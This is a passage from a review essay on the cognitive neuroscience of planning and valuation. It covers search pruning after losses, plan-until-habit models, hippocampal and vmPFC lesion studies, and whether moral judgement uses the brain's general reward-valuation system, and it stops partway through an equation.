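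The important result is that people still thought of options that met the old standard, even though they could apply the new one when choosing. Their final choices are less surprising, because the instructions told them what counted as a good answer, and when the task involved months, they also earned money for good answers.

### Cutting branches after a loss

A planner with a few candidates in mind has to decide which of their consequences to examine. Huys and colleagues tested 46 volunteers to find out whether a large loss makes people stop looking further ahead. Their six-state task is the source of the amounts in the A/B tree. At the start of each round, a volunteer was placed in a random state and told how many moves to make, between two and eight. Each move brought a fixed gain or loss: +140, +20, −20 or one much larger loss.

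The volunteers had practised until they could reach a target state in nine attempts out of ten, so they knew the map. On half the trials, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing the result of each, which forced them to plan ahead.

The large loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the 140 group, at least one of the best routes always avoided the loss, so a person could ignore everything beyond it and still find a best route. In the other groups, the best route sometimes ran through the loss to reach a gain of 140 beyond it.

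Huys and colleagues compared several models of how the volunteers chose. The simplest searched every branch to the end and gave the higher value to the action that people actually took 77% of the time. The pruning model could stop early and count everything beyond that point as zero. It had one probability of stopping after a large loss, p, and another for stopping after any other move, g. The value of an action was therefore

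Q(s, a) = r + (1 − p)V(s′) after a large loss

Q(s, a) = r + (1 − g)V(s′) after any other move

On the A/B tree, a planner who always stops at a large loss values A at −70 because she never counts the 140 that follows. She still values B at 40, so she chooses it and ends up 30 worse off than with A. She can make the same mistake if she stops only some of the time. With g at 0, she values A at −70 + 140(1 − p), which drops below 40 once p exceeds about 0.21. If p and g are equal, the formula is the same as ordinary discounting, and A and B tie when both probabilities are 0.25, equivalent to the discount factor of 0.75 in the earlier example.

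Dislike of losses could also lead people to avoid A. Huys and colleagues estimated that the volunteers weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain. At that rate the loss of 70 counts as 98, and A is worth 42, still slightly more than B. Loss aversion would have to be stronger than this to reverse the choice, whereas a modest tendency to stop is enough. Pruning improved the models' fit to the data even after they allowed for loss aversion, but adding loss aversion to the best pruning model did not improve the fit.

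The best model matched 91% of choices. The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves in 14 of 15 people in the −70 group, 12 of 16 in the −100 group and 14 of 15 in the −140 group. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they pruned, although pruning cost money in only two of them. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex, like that of pigeons that keep pecking at a light associated with food even when pecking cancels the food.

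People sometimes planned past a loss. With few moves left, they would accept an immediate loss of 70 to reach a gain of 140, but they tended to avoid the same sequence when it came later in a longer plan. The study gives good evidence that losses shorten the search. Its evidence that people can't adjust this to suit the task is weaker, because with about 15 people per group it could have missed a moderate difference in pruning.

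In Huys's task, a volunteer in state 6 could move to state 1 for a loss of 20 or to state 3 for a gain of 20. State 1 was usually attractive because the next move from it could earn 140. When only one move remained, volunteers could no longer earn the 140 and state 3 was plainly better, yet they moved to state 1 about 40% of the time. The best model explained this by adding a learned attraction to states that had usually led to reward. Cached value therefore affected the final choice in this task, whereas Morris and colleagues found little sign of such an effect in theirs. Huys's volunteers had to keep track of the number of moves left, which may have made the learned attraction harder to override.

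People also simplify a search by dividing it into pieces. Huys, Faulkner and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, found that volunteers set subgoals, reused favourite sequences of moves and still pruned after large losses within each piece. Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, give an example from that study. The best five-move route from one state included three losses of 70 and two gains of 140, for a total of 70. People most often took the second-best route, worth 60. Most of their pieces ended with the gain of 140, so the value of an outcome helped determine how they divided the problem as well as which branches they followed.

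*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that people playing a three-step spaceship game also ignored unlikely outcomes, so low value isn't the only reason people drop a branch. If someone fails to consider a branch, an observer can't infer from that alone that she judged it bad.

### Stopping early and filling in the rest

A search that stops early needs some number for whatever lies beyond. The main pruning model used zero. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people use a cached value instead, and called this strategy plan-until-habit. A planner looks k steps ahead, adds up the rewards she foresees, and takes the value of everything after that from memory:

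Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ_cached(sₖ, aₖ)

Here sₖ is the state she reaches after k steps, and aₖ is the best action there according to her cached values. She relies entirely on habit when k is 0 and plans fully when k covers the whole tree.

With k = 1 and γ = 1, the planner sees the loss of 70 in option A and adds the next state's cached value of 140. This makes A worth 70, so she avoids the pruner's mistake. But if the organisers announce that they have cancelled the final payment, she still chooses A, because she doesn't look far enough ahead to use the news. If her cached value moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, it falls to 126, 113 and 102 over three unpaid trips, and A's value falls to 56, 43 and 32. She switches to B after the third trip, whereas the purely model-free learner described earlier needed nine.

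Keramati and colleagues tested the idea with a three-stage game. Two choices led through two uncertain transitions to one of four final states. Each transition had a common result (70% of the time) and a rare one (30%). One final state held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved. After a rewarded trial, the three strategies differ in when they repeat the first choice:

| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full planning | Plan-until-habit | Pure habit |
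|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

The full planner picks whichever first choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarded final state. The plan-until-habit planner looks ahead only to the second stage, where the latest reward has raised a cached value, so it ignores the second transition. A purely habitual agent repeats whatever it did before the reward.

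One group of 15 people had two seconds for each response, and another group of 15 had 700 milliseconds. The slower-paced group showed clear signs of full planning but only inconsistent signs of plan-until-habit. The hurried group showed both. Under time pressure, full planning was weaker and plan-until-habit was stronger, though the latter increased only after rewarded trials. In both groups, the best model of the first choice combined these two strategies without pure habit. The samples were small, but the results support the idea that people plan less far ahead when they have less time and use stored values in place of the later steps.

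Stopping and counting the rest as zero could not explain these choices, because the first stage gave no reward and both options would have been worth zero. In the six-state task, by contrast, Huys and colleagues found no improvement when they replaced the zeros with learned values. The conflict may be due to a difference between the tasks. In the six-state task, a state's learned value averaged over rounds with many moves left and rounds with few, so it was often a poor guide to the reward still obtainable.

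Instead of stopping by reflex or at a fixed depth, a planner can weigh the expected benefit of looking further. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents a model that searches where further thought is most likely to be worthwhile and uses cached values for the branches it leaves unexamined. Suppose option A's first step loses 70, and the planner thinks its second step is equally likely to gain 140 or nothing. A is worth 0 on average, so without checking she would choose B, which is worth 40. If she checks, half the time she finds that A is worth 70 and gains 30 by switching. Checking therefore gains her 15 on average, and she should do it if that outweighs the effort. If the second step could gain at most 100, A could never be worth more than 30, so checking could not change her choice and she should ignore the branch.

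On this account the planner evaluates the search itself as well as its outcomes. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that models of this kind reproduce how time pressure affects how deeply people search and how reward size affects where they search. They also describe a task in which people traced rewarding paths through a lattice of disks scrolling down a touchscreen. Participants saved effort by looking less far ahead or replanning less often, while keeping their calculations just as precise.

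### The dispute over the two-step task

Much of the case for separate model-free and model-based valuation comes from the two-step task, but critics doubt that the task can distinguish them. Suppose a participant chooses the left-hand stimulus, reaches a blue pair of options that usually follows the right-hand one, and wins. On the standard reading, a model-free learner would choose left again, while a model-based learner would switch to right.

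But a learner can make that switch without a model of the transitions. It could treat "the last win came from blue" as a cue and learn from experience that choosing right tends to win after that cue. It would store one value for each combination of cue and choice, and its behaviour would look like planning. Conversely, a participant who wrongly believes that the first choice directly affects the odds of winning could plan carefully on that belief and go back to the left-hand stimulus, as a model-free learner would.

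Keramati and colleagues note that researchers might mistake a single planning system with adjustable depth for two competing systems. At the last choice in a shallow task, a person can look either zero steps ahead or one, so a single system would produce a mixture of two patterns. In their experiment, people who relied more on plan-until-habit at the first stage also relied more on habit at the second. A personal tendency to look less far ahead would explain both.

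The two kinds of value may not have separate origins. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that people can plan when they make a choice, receive a reward or rest, and that a model-free system could learn from the results of this planning. A stored value might then come from earlier planning, as in the Dyna-Q algorithm.

People may also repeat an action out of habit because they have done it often, whether or not it went well. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had 600 milliseconds to respond, and models worked better if habits grew stronger with repetition. In the experiments on what comes to mind, by contrast, past value had a larger or more reliable effect than past frequency.

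Despite this criticism, an estimate that ignores the present context still differs from one that takes it into account. Morris and colleagues separated the two without using the two-step task, by changing what counted as a good answer. The criticism applies to the further claim that a separate system produces each kind of estimate.

### One valuation system or two forms of value

The experiments fit at least two accounts of human valuation. In one, a single system works both when options are proposed and when one is chosen. It responds first to a vague question, such as what would be good for dinner, and then to a more detailed one, such as what would be good after dental surgery. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, describes a structure that could support this: a network of objects, actions and places, each with a value, and links that represent how likely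 one is to follow another. A planner generates options by following the links and uses the values along the way to help it decide. Kolodny also warns that the wording of a question can mislead researchers. For example, asking whether options come from memory, automatic perception or creative thought may suggest that these are three distinct processes. The same caution applies to treating proposing and choosing as the work of separate systems.

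Morris and colleagues favour the other account, in which people use cached values to generate options and context-specific values to choose between them. This explains why new instructions immediately changed which options people chose but had much less effect on which options came to mind. However, a single system could produce the same result if it had time to use the new instructions only after an option had come to mind.

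A training experiment could help separate these accounts. Researchers could announce that a favourite option has become worthless, then measure what comes to mind over many decisions. If people store a separate average of past results, the option should keep coming to mind, even when people have plenty of time, until repeated bad results have lowered that average. If one system responds to whatever information it has, the option should come to mind less often as soon as people have time to take in the announcement.

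For now, the behavioural evidence favours the view that people estimate value in two ways, by averaging over past outcomes and by working out the consequences in the present case. These are different algorithms, but they may share a representation, because plan-until-habit adds a remembered value to the rewards predicted by planning, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. Behaviour can't show whether the same brain tissue produces both, although damage to the vmPFC, a region closely tied to valuation, can impair people's ability to come up with good options.

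## Which brain regions build plans and which value them

Brain scans and the effects of brain damage help show whether the same tissue imagines a future and judges how good it is. Most of this evidence concerns the hippocampus and the vmPFC. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps people remember events and find their way around. The vmPFC is closely tied to valuation, but damage to it disturbs how people imagine a future as well as how they judge it. The evidence therefore fits the hippocampus better than the vmPFC in the simplest division of labour, where the hippocampus builds the imagined future and the vmPFC judges it.

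### Imagining an event and judging it

The default mode network is a set of brain regions that become active when people remember the past or imagine the future. In *The Ventral and Dorsal Default Mode Networks Are Dissociably Modulated*, Lee, Parthasarathi and Kable (2021) asked whether imagining the future consists of two processes, constructing an event and evaluating it, that depend on different parts of this network. They scanned people who were imagining future events. They varied the events' vividness to change the work of constructing them, and separately varied their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they were) to change the work of evaluating them.

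The ventral part of the network, which belongs to the medial temporal lobe system, responded to vividness but not to valence, and the dorsal part did the reverse. This is the separate modifiability that Woo and colleagues looked for in pain and rejection, and it counts against explaining both responses by a single general process such as attention. But participants did not have to choose a course of action, so the result concerns only one part of planning, imagining an event, and not the search through alternatives.

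A similar split appears in memory. Curko, Samide and colleagues (2026), in *Remembered Event Features Shape Default Mode Network Engagement during Emotional Memory Recall*, showed people short news videos and scanned their brains while they recalled the videos. Activity in a medial temporal subnetwork correlated with the number of perceptual details people recalled, and activity in a dorsomedial subnetwork correlated with the emotional valence of the memory. Since participants were remembering scenes rather than inventing them, the medial temporal subnetwork probably handles scene detail whether the scene is new or old. The two studies use different names for the area that tracks valence, and it may not be the same area in both.

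Other results suggest that the separation is less clear. In *Reward and Novelty Enhance Imagination of Future Events in a Motivational-Episodic Network* (2015), people imagined future events in response to single words, some of which carried a reward. While they constructed events from the rewarded words, activity rose in the ventral striatum and the dopamine-producing midbrain, which both respond to reward, but also in the hippocampus. The reward was tied to the word rather than the imagined event, so people may simply have tried harder. The vmPFC was more active when people imagined even neutral events than during a control task about general knowledge. This is some evidence against the idea that the vmPFC only attaches values to events that other regions have built.

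### Value signals while people plan

A planner adds an immediate reward to the value of what comes later. A 2025 preprint, *Neural Encoding of Immediate and Instrumental Value During Planning*, looked for these two quantities in the brain. Participants in a scanner repeatedly chose between two options. Each option had an immediate value in money and a known instrumental value, which is its worth for later gains. In the A/B tree, for example, option A had an immediate value of −70 and an instrumental value of 140.

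Activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to reward, rose with instrumental value. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the insula fell as immediate value rose. The brain therefore seems to treat the two amounts differently, but both are values. The experiment can't separate prediction from scoring, because participants already knew what each option was worth for the future and didn't need to search for it. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and insula might be more active for low payments because accepting less money now is unpleasant, or because it makes the choice harder.

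*Neural Signatures of Tree Search*, a conference abstract by Arfaei, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), reports a study that comes closer to observing a search in progress. The researchers used the board game four-in-a-row and the model of the game that has a separate scorer and search. They fitted the model to 35 games that each of the 35 participants had played against a computer outside the scanner. In the scanner, each participant saw 216 board positions and had 15 seconds to choose a move in each. Participants had to wait the full 15 seconds even if they answered early, which removed the incentive to rush. One of the positions later became the start of a game for a cash bonus.

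For every position, the fitted model calculated a myopic value, which scored the board as it stood from features such as three pieces in a row, and a tree-search value, which scored it after looking ahead. Arfaei and colleagues chose positions where the two values were uncorrelated, so a brain signal that correlated with one would not automatically correlate with the other. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the tree-search value (p = 0.004). When Arfaei and colleagues divided the thinking time into thirds, the signal's correlation with the myopic value peaked earlier than its correlation with the tree-search value.

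One would expect this if a quick score reaches the striatum first and a search then refines it. The scan doesn't show where the search takes place, so the timing is equally consistent with two parts that exchange results and with a single mechanism that both searches and scores. A good position also makes a player more confident of winning, and the striatum might respond to that confidence.

Arfaei and colleagues also found that boards with similar features produced similar patterns of activity in the precuneus and the angular gyrus, two regions of the default mode network. The model calculates its scores from these features, so the activity could reflect a description of the board, a step towards valuing it, or both.

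### Four-in-a-row after vmPFC damage

Studies of brain damage test whether planning needs these regions. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues gave the same game to ten patients with vmPFC damage, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people of similar age (*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, 2025). Each participant played 40 games against computer opponents that became harder after the participant won and easier after the participant lost.

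The vmPFC patients played worse, with a median Elo rating (a measure of playing strength used in chess) of −66, against 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for the healthy group. On the usual Elo scale, someone rated 100 points below an opponent can expect to score about 36%. General mental decline is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the larger pool from which nearly all these patients came, those with and without vmPFC damage did equally well on tests of reading, reasoning, attention and spatial memory. Among the patients, more damage within the vmPFC predicted a lower rating, but the total amount of damage did not.

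Holton and colleagues then fitted the four-in-a-row model to each person's moves and used three measures from it to find out what had gone wrong. Depth is the average length of the model's highest-rated line of play. The feature drop rate is the probability of overlooking a relevant pattern on the board. Heuristic quality is how closely a person's scores for positions, based on the weight she gives each pattern, match an ideal player's.

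To see how large the differences were, one can pair every vmPFC patient with every control and count the pairs in which the patient did worse. If the groups were equally good, the figure would be about 50%. The test statistics that Holton and colleagues report give these percentages:

| Measure | Against the 8 other patients | Against the 30 healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | 83% (p = 0.021) | 76% (p = 0.014) |
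| Feature drop rate | 90% (p = 0.002) | 82% (p = 0.001) |
| Depth | 81% (p = 0.013) | 66% (p = 0.073) |
| Heuristic quality | 71% (p = 0.072) | 65% (p = 0.078) |

Holton and colleagues conclude that vmPFC damage makes people overlook things and look less far ahead, but does not significantly impair the heuristics they use to evaluate moves. The evidence for oversights is good, since the difference from both control groups was large and remained after correcting for age and education. The correction mattered because the healthy group had more schooling.

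The contrast between depth and heuristic quality is much weaker. In the comparison with healthy people, the two results are almost identical, and neither is significant. They differ only in the comparison with eight other patients. When Holton and colleagues pooled the control groups, depth was significantly lower in the vmPFC patients (p = 0.035), who did worse in 69% of pairs. They report no such test for heuristic quality, but the same calculation gives 67% of pairs and a p-value of about 0.06. A study of this size can't establish that the vmPFC patients had lost search and kept valuation.

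### Search, valuation or attention

Suppose a player can either extend a pair to three in a row, which she values at 6, or build two new pairs worth 2 each. If she sees everything, she extends the pair. If she overlooks the three in a row, she builds the new pairs. She would also build them if she noticed the three but valued it at only 3. A player who sees everything and weights it sensibly might still choose the wrong move because she stopped looking ahead before reaching the opponent's reply.

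A single move isn't enough to tell these mistakes apart, but 40 games are. A wrong weight causes the same error every time the situation arises, while an oversight causes it only some of the time. A search that is too short causes errors mainly when the bad consequences come several moves later. These patterns make it possible to estimate the model's parameters, and they give some reason to treat the three measures as independent.

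The independence is incomplete, though. In the model, overlooking a pattern means setting its weight to zero for that move, everywhere in the tree, so the parameter that Holton and colleagues interpret as attention acts inside the scorer. A patient who never looked at the three in a row would get the same feature drop rate as one who saw it but failed to add it to the total. Holton and colleagues acknowledge both readings and suggest tracking eye movements to tell them apart. Earlier studies support both, since vmPFC patients have trouble with decisions that combine several attributes and also direct less attention to valuable things.

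A change in the scores can also change how deep the search goes, because the search extends whichever line currently looks best and drops moves that score too far below the best one. Holton and colleagues mention that shallow search could also come from damage to an internal map of how the task works or from steep discounting of later rewards. Steep discounting would be a fault in valuation, even though it would look like a fault in search.

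Giving the patients part of the computation would also help show which step is impaired. If they played normally once every relevant pattern on the board was highlighted, their problem would be noticing those patterns. If that failed but printed values for the resulting positions restored normal play, they would be unable to value the positions themselves.

The patients had earlier done the two-step task as part of a larger group of 30 people with vmPFC damage, 19 with other damage and 20 healthy people. One of four shapes gave a reward 80% of the time and the others about 8%, and the good shape changed every 32 trials. All three groups chose better than chance and did not differ significantly in accuracy or strategy.

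None of the groups showed significant model-based planning that vmPFC damage could have impaired, so the results don't show that the damage spares simple planning. People in every group slowed down after a rare transition, which suggests that they had learned how the task worked, but they apparently didn't use that knowledge to choose. Older people often plan less in this task, and planning earns little more money than simpler strategies do.

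### The hippocampus and the use of a map

Hippocampal damage impairs performance on the two-step task in people who would otherwise plan in it. Holton and colleagues cite this result from Vikbladh and colleagues (2019), who also tested memory for places. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020) report in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* that healthy people who planned more in the task also better remembered where things were relative to boundaries such as walls. Hippocampal damage weakened this link.

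The link between planning and place memory was weaker after damage to the hippocampus, but it should have stayed the same if it came only from differences in alertness. This suggests that planning and place memory both use the hippocampus, perhaps because both need a map of what leads to what. The inference isn't certain, because a correlation also shrinks when everyone in a group scores similarly badly. It also leaves open whether the hippocampus helps to value what the map contains.

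Geerts and colleagues review experiments in which rats learned to find food in one arm of a plus-shaped maze, always starting from the same place. The experimenters then started them from the opposite side. A rat that remembers the location still goes to the same arm, while a rat that remembers the turn goes to the opposite one. Early in training most rats went by location, but inactivating the hippocampus made more of them repeat the turn. In another experiment, rats ate their fill of the food beforehand, which made the reward less valuable. Healthy rats then switched from going by location to repeating the turn, while rats with hippocampal damage repeated the turn whether or not they were hungry.

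So behaviour that depended on the hippocampus also responded to a change in value. But several other studies found that hippocampal damage did not affect how rats learned which action produces which outcome, a hallmark of model-based planning. The hippocampus may matter mainly when an animal has to know the relationships among many places or stimuli. Geerts and colleagues model the hippocampus as a successor representation together with a record of rewards, so in their model it both makes predictions and assigns value.

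The 2018 review by McCormick and colleagues describes two patients whose route planning failed in different ways. One of them, TT, a former London taxi driver with hippocampal damage, still recognised landmarks and could point towards places across the city. In a virtual version of London, he drove well on main roads but got lost when the route required smaller streets. McCormick and colleagues suggest that he couldn't picture in advance where he had to turn.

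LG, who had vmPFC damage, set off correctly from the centre of his home town to his workplace, but then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have been, and frequent reminders of the goal solved the problem, so he evidently knew the way. An old habit, or an old value, replaced the current goal, much as people in the dinner experiments thought of foods they usually liked. A single case is weak evidence, but LG's mistake is hard to describe as a loss of either search or valuation alone.

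### Moral judgement after hippocampal and vmPFC damage

Researchers can use moral dilemmas to test evaluation when the consequences are already stated. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave 50 written scenarios to five men with damage to both hippocampi and to 11 healthy men. An illness that inflames this part of the brain had made the patients' hippocampi about 17% smaller than the controls' on the left side and 12% smaller on the right. Scans found no other consistent loss of grey matter.

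Thirteen of the scenarios set a serious personal harm against a greater benefit. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway. The utilitarian answer is to accept the harm because it saves more lives. The deontological answer is to refuse to harm anyone, whatever the benefit.

The patients accepted the harm in 33.8% of these 13 scenarios (about four) and the controls in 65.0% (eight or nine). The difference was large for such a small study (Cohen's d = 1.90). The patients could follow the stories, since they answered the other scenarios much as the controls did, including those with no moral content, and rejected every act that was plainly selfish and cruel.

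Patients with vmPFC damage, by contrast, usually accept the harm more often than healthy people do. In 2016, McCormick and colleagues compared their hippocampal patients with six vmPFC patients whom Koenigs and colleagues had tested on the same scenarios in 2007. The six vmPFC patients accepted the harm in 70.5% of cases, significantly more than the hippocampal patients. But their rate was only 5.5 percentage points above that of the healthy men in the 2016 study, and it varied a great deal from patient to patient. Most of the gap between the two patient groups comes from the hippocampal patients' low rate. The evidence that vmPFC damage raises the rate comes from comparisons with other controls, in Koenigs's study and several others.

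McCormick and colleagues also recorded skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, in the five patients and ten of the controls. In normalised units, the average response to the difficult dilemmas was 0.68 in the patients and −0.01 in the controls. They propose that the patients felt a strong aversion to causing harm and couldn't overcome it. Afterwards, most controls said they had pictured these dilemmas in special detail and weighed the future benefits. Most patients reported no special detail and described their answers as gut feeling.

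The skin responses only partly support this explanation. The patients' responses were also higher than the other group's (0.28 against −0.26) when they read scenarios without moral content, such as one about how many bushels of turnips to harvest. The difference between the groups did not depend significantly on the type of scenario. So the patients were more aroused throughout, although their answers changed only in the difficult dilemmas. General arousal might matter only when feeling and calculation conflict, but the experiment did not test that.

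The patients can't have failed to predict the consequences either, because they learned from the final question that the other crew members would live. They still gave this less weight than the controls did. If McCormick and colleagues are right about imagery, picturing an outcome adds to its weight in a decision, so the hippocampus would contribute more to evaluation than facts about the future.

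The result may not hold for all patients with amnesia. Craver and colleagues (2016) found no deontological bias in patients whose damage included the hippocampi but extended beyond them. They asked whether the acts were morally acceptable, while McCormick and colleagues asked "Would you…?". McCormick and colleagues suspect that the first question arouses less emotion. It is also about judging an act rather than choosing one, and hippocampal damage might change which act people would choose without changing which acts they think are wrong.

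The 2018 review describes work by Croft and colleagues (2010), who told patients that someone had done something morally wrong. Patients with hippocampal damage changed their opinion of the person more than healthy people did, while patients with vmPFC damage hardly changed it. This suggests that vmPFC damage alters verdicts too. Judging a stranger's conduct requires no plan, and the ability to find an act wrong evidently survives serious hippocampal damage.

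The vmPFC patients' judgements are harder to explain as a simple loss of evaluation. According to McCormick and colleagues, they base moral judgements mainly on outcomes and neglect intentions, so they misjudge both attempted and accidental harm. They still rank outcomes, preferring those with more survivors. Other considerations, such as the aversion to killing, seem not to influence them. In one study, their skin conductance did not rise when they read personal dilemmas.

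### Whether the lesions separate two parts

The most useful evidence comes from tasks on which the two groups of patients fail in opposite ways. McCormick and colleagues describe several in the 2018 review. In delay discounting, a person might choose between £5 now and £15 in a week. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from decks, some of which pay large amounts but cost players even more over time.

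| Task | Hippocampal damage | vmPFC damage |
|---|---|---|
| Describing one moment of a past or future event | Little detail | As much detail as healthy people |
| Describing a whole event as it unfolds | Little detail | Little detail |
| Delay discounting | Normal | Usually a stronger preference for immediate reward |
| Iowa Gambling Task | No preference for any deck | Preference for the risky decks |
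| Difficult moral dilemmas | Fewer utilitarian answers in one study, no bias in another | More utilitarian answers |

There is a double dissociation between describing a single moment and weighing a delayed reward, so constructing scenes and valuing rewards must rely to different degrees on at least two parts of the brain. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, and the results come from different studies with different patients. Holton and colleagues also note that findings on discounting after vmPFC damage have conflicted.

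The second row of the table makes it harder to draw a conclusion about the vmPFC. Patients with vmPFC damage can describe a dinner but have trouble describing how the evening continued, and planning requires that kind of continuation. McCormick and colleagues propose that the vmPFC supervises scene construction by prompting the hippocampus to build one scene and then the next. On this account, the patients gamble and act impulsively because they don't bring the consequences to mind, and they may have no separate fault in valuation.

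Delay discounting is a problem for this account. If a lack of mental scenes were enough to make people prefer immediate rewards, patients with hippocampal damage should prefer them too, and usually they don't. McCormick and colleagues could reply that the vmPFC also starts other kinds of reflection, including thinking in words, which hippocampal patients still do. But then the supervisor would take part in nearly every decision, and it would be hard to find a result that counts against the account.

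The injuries add to the uncertainty. Holton and colleagues placed a patient in the vmPFC group if the damage overlapped at all with a standard map of the region. In three of the ten four-in-a-row patients, the damage extended to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex or the ventral striatum, where Arfaei and colleagues found the signal for tree-search value. Most of the injuries came from bleeding around the brain. Surgeons often close the burst vessel with a metal clip, which can rule out the scan that would show whether the fibres to the hippocampus survive. The 2016 patients had cleaner damage, but there were only five of them.

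Even so, one experiment in the review supports the idea of separate parts that exchange information. Healthy people became more willing to wait for a reward if they first imagined a relevant future event, such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months. Patients with hippocampal damage did not, although they valued delayed rewards normally when they weren't told to imagine anything. Imagined scenes therefore seem to influence valuation when they are available, but valuation can work without them.

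The lesion evidence makes it unlikely that a single undivided mechanism both builds and values futures. It gives much less support to a division in which the hippocampus plans and the vmPFC evaluates, since the vmPFC appears to contribute to both. McCormick and colleagues suggest testing this by showing patients with hippocampal damage the moral dilemmas as pictures that stay in view while they decide. If their answers then matched those of healthy people, their ability to evaluate would be intact, and they would have lacked only the scenes to evaluate.

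## Whether moral judgement uses the same valuation system

Damage to the vmPFC changes how people answer moral dilemmas, but we can't infer from this what the region contributes. The brain might value a stranger's life in the same way as a sum of money. Alternatively, other regions might work out how bad an act is and send the result to the vmPFC only when someone has to weigh it against something else, such as profit. Brain scans of healthy people fit the second account somewhat better, though few experiments compare moral and monetary value directly.

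### The common currency and social brain hypotheses

The common currency hypothesis begins with a practical problem. Someone who can earn money by letting a stranger suffer has to compare two very different things. The argument has four steps:

1. To choose between unlike options, the brain has to express their worth on one scale.
2. Certain regions carry this scale, chiefly the vmPFC and the striatum.
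3. Moral considerations enter the comparison as amounts on the same scale.
4. People therefore use the general valuation system when they make moral judgements.

The second step is well supported outside morality by studies of food, money, art and praise. The first is less secure than it looks, because a person can choose between unlike things by following a rule. In *From moral concern to moral constraint*, Cushman notes that brain researchers treat moral decisions as ordinary ones, yet people often experience morality as an absolute limit on what they may do. In a decision tree, an absolute limit removes a branch, while a moral penalty only lowers its value. The two are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. If nobody offers more than 500 francs, someone who would betray a friend for 1,000 makes the same choices as someone who never would.

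The fourth step also goes further than the third. Judging which of two thefts is worse doesn't require weighing moral value against other kinds of value, so it might not need the common scale even if such trade-offs do.

The rival social brain hypothesis holds that life in complex groups shaped specialised brain processes for dealing with other people, and that moral choices rely on them. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, correlates with social but not non-social features of the environment. They also cite some scans that show signals about oneself and about others in different parts of the prefrontal cortex. The scans are more relevant because brain size reveals little about which circuits produce moral judgements.

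This hypothesis predicts that moral choices use brain regions that similar non-social choices do not. This could be true even if no brain region were reserved for morality, because moral cases usually require people to understand what others want and intend. Greene and Young (2020) conclude that, so far, none of the neural systems that shape moral thinking appears to be specifically moral. A region used in moral judgement can therefore lie outside the reward system and still serve many other purposes.

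### Expected lives and ill-gotten money

Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, scanned people while they considered hypothetical life-and-death dilemmas that varied in the number of lives at stake and the probability of losing them. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths, which is 20 for both a 50% chance of losing 40 people and the certain loss of 20. Activity in the ventral striatum and the vmPFC correlated with the expected number of lives lost or saved, as it does with expected money in financial gambles.

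Shenhav told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that such decisions seem to depend on structures that evolved for more basic choices, such as how to obtain calories. The scans can't test that evolutionary claim, but they do support the second and third steps of the argument for at least one ingredient of moral judgement, the expected number of deaths. This ingredient is narrow, because two people can agree that an act would save 20 lives and still disagree about whether it is right.

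Fang, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Post-conventional moral reasoning is associated with increased ventral striatal activity*, looked for a link between people's moral reasoning and activity in their reward system. They gave 64 business students a test of how far they reason from ethical principles instead of self-interest or existing rules. Students with higher scores had more blood flow at rest in the ventral striatum (r = 0.39) and the vmPFC (r = 0.34). But in the scanner the students either rested or played a game with money, and made no moral judgements. The correlations also account for only about 15% and 12% of the variation in scores, and something else about these students could explain both their reasoning and their blood flow.

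Molly Crockett and colleagues studied choices with real consequences. A participant could earn extra money by accepting extra electric shocks, which went either to her or to an anonymous stranger. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the equations that best described these choices:

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

P(choose the more harmful option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the participant's aversion to harm. V is the value of the more harmful option compared with the other one, and β sets how consistently she picks the option she values more. She is indifferent when V is zero, which happens when each extra shock brings her κ/(1 − κ) extra units of money. That amount is one unit when κ is 0.5 and one and a half when κ is 0.6.

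On average, people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, so κ was higher for the stranger. Either they found the stranger's pain worse than their own, or they valued money less when it came from hurting someone else. The scans supported the second explanation. In people with a stronger preference for sparing the stranger, the dorsal striatum responded less to money earned by shocking the stranger than to money earned by shocking themselves. The preference did not correlate with any region's response to the stranger's pain compared with the participant's own.

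So a moral consideration changed a value signal in the reward system, much as the third step predicts. But the signal was for money, and every choice involved trading money against pain, so the experiment doesn't show that the striatum helps people judge cases that don't involve money.

### Lives and money in the same people

Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, separated moral from financial value by giving 25 students a task for each kind. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and 20 to 120 francs up to 180 days later. In the moral task, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that doctors could use the organs to save one to ten other people. The patient had one of six criminal records, ranging from none to serial killing.

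One equation described the choices in both tasks:

value of the later money = amount / (1 + K_f × T)

value of saving the group = number of lives / (1 + K_m × D)

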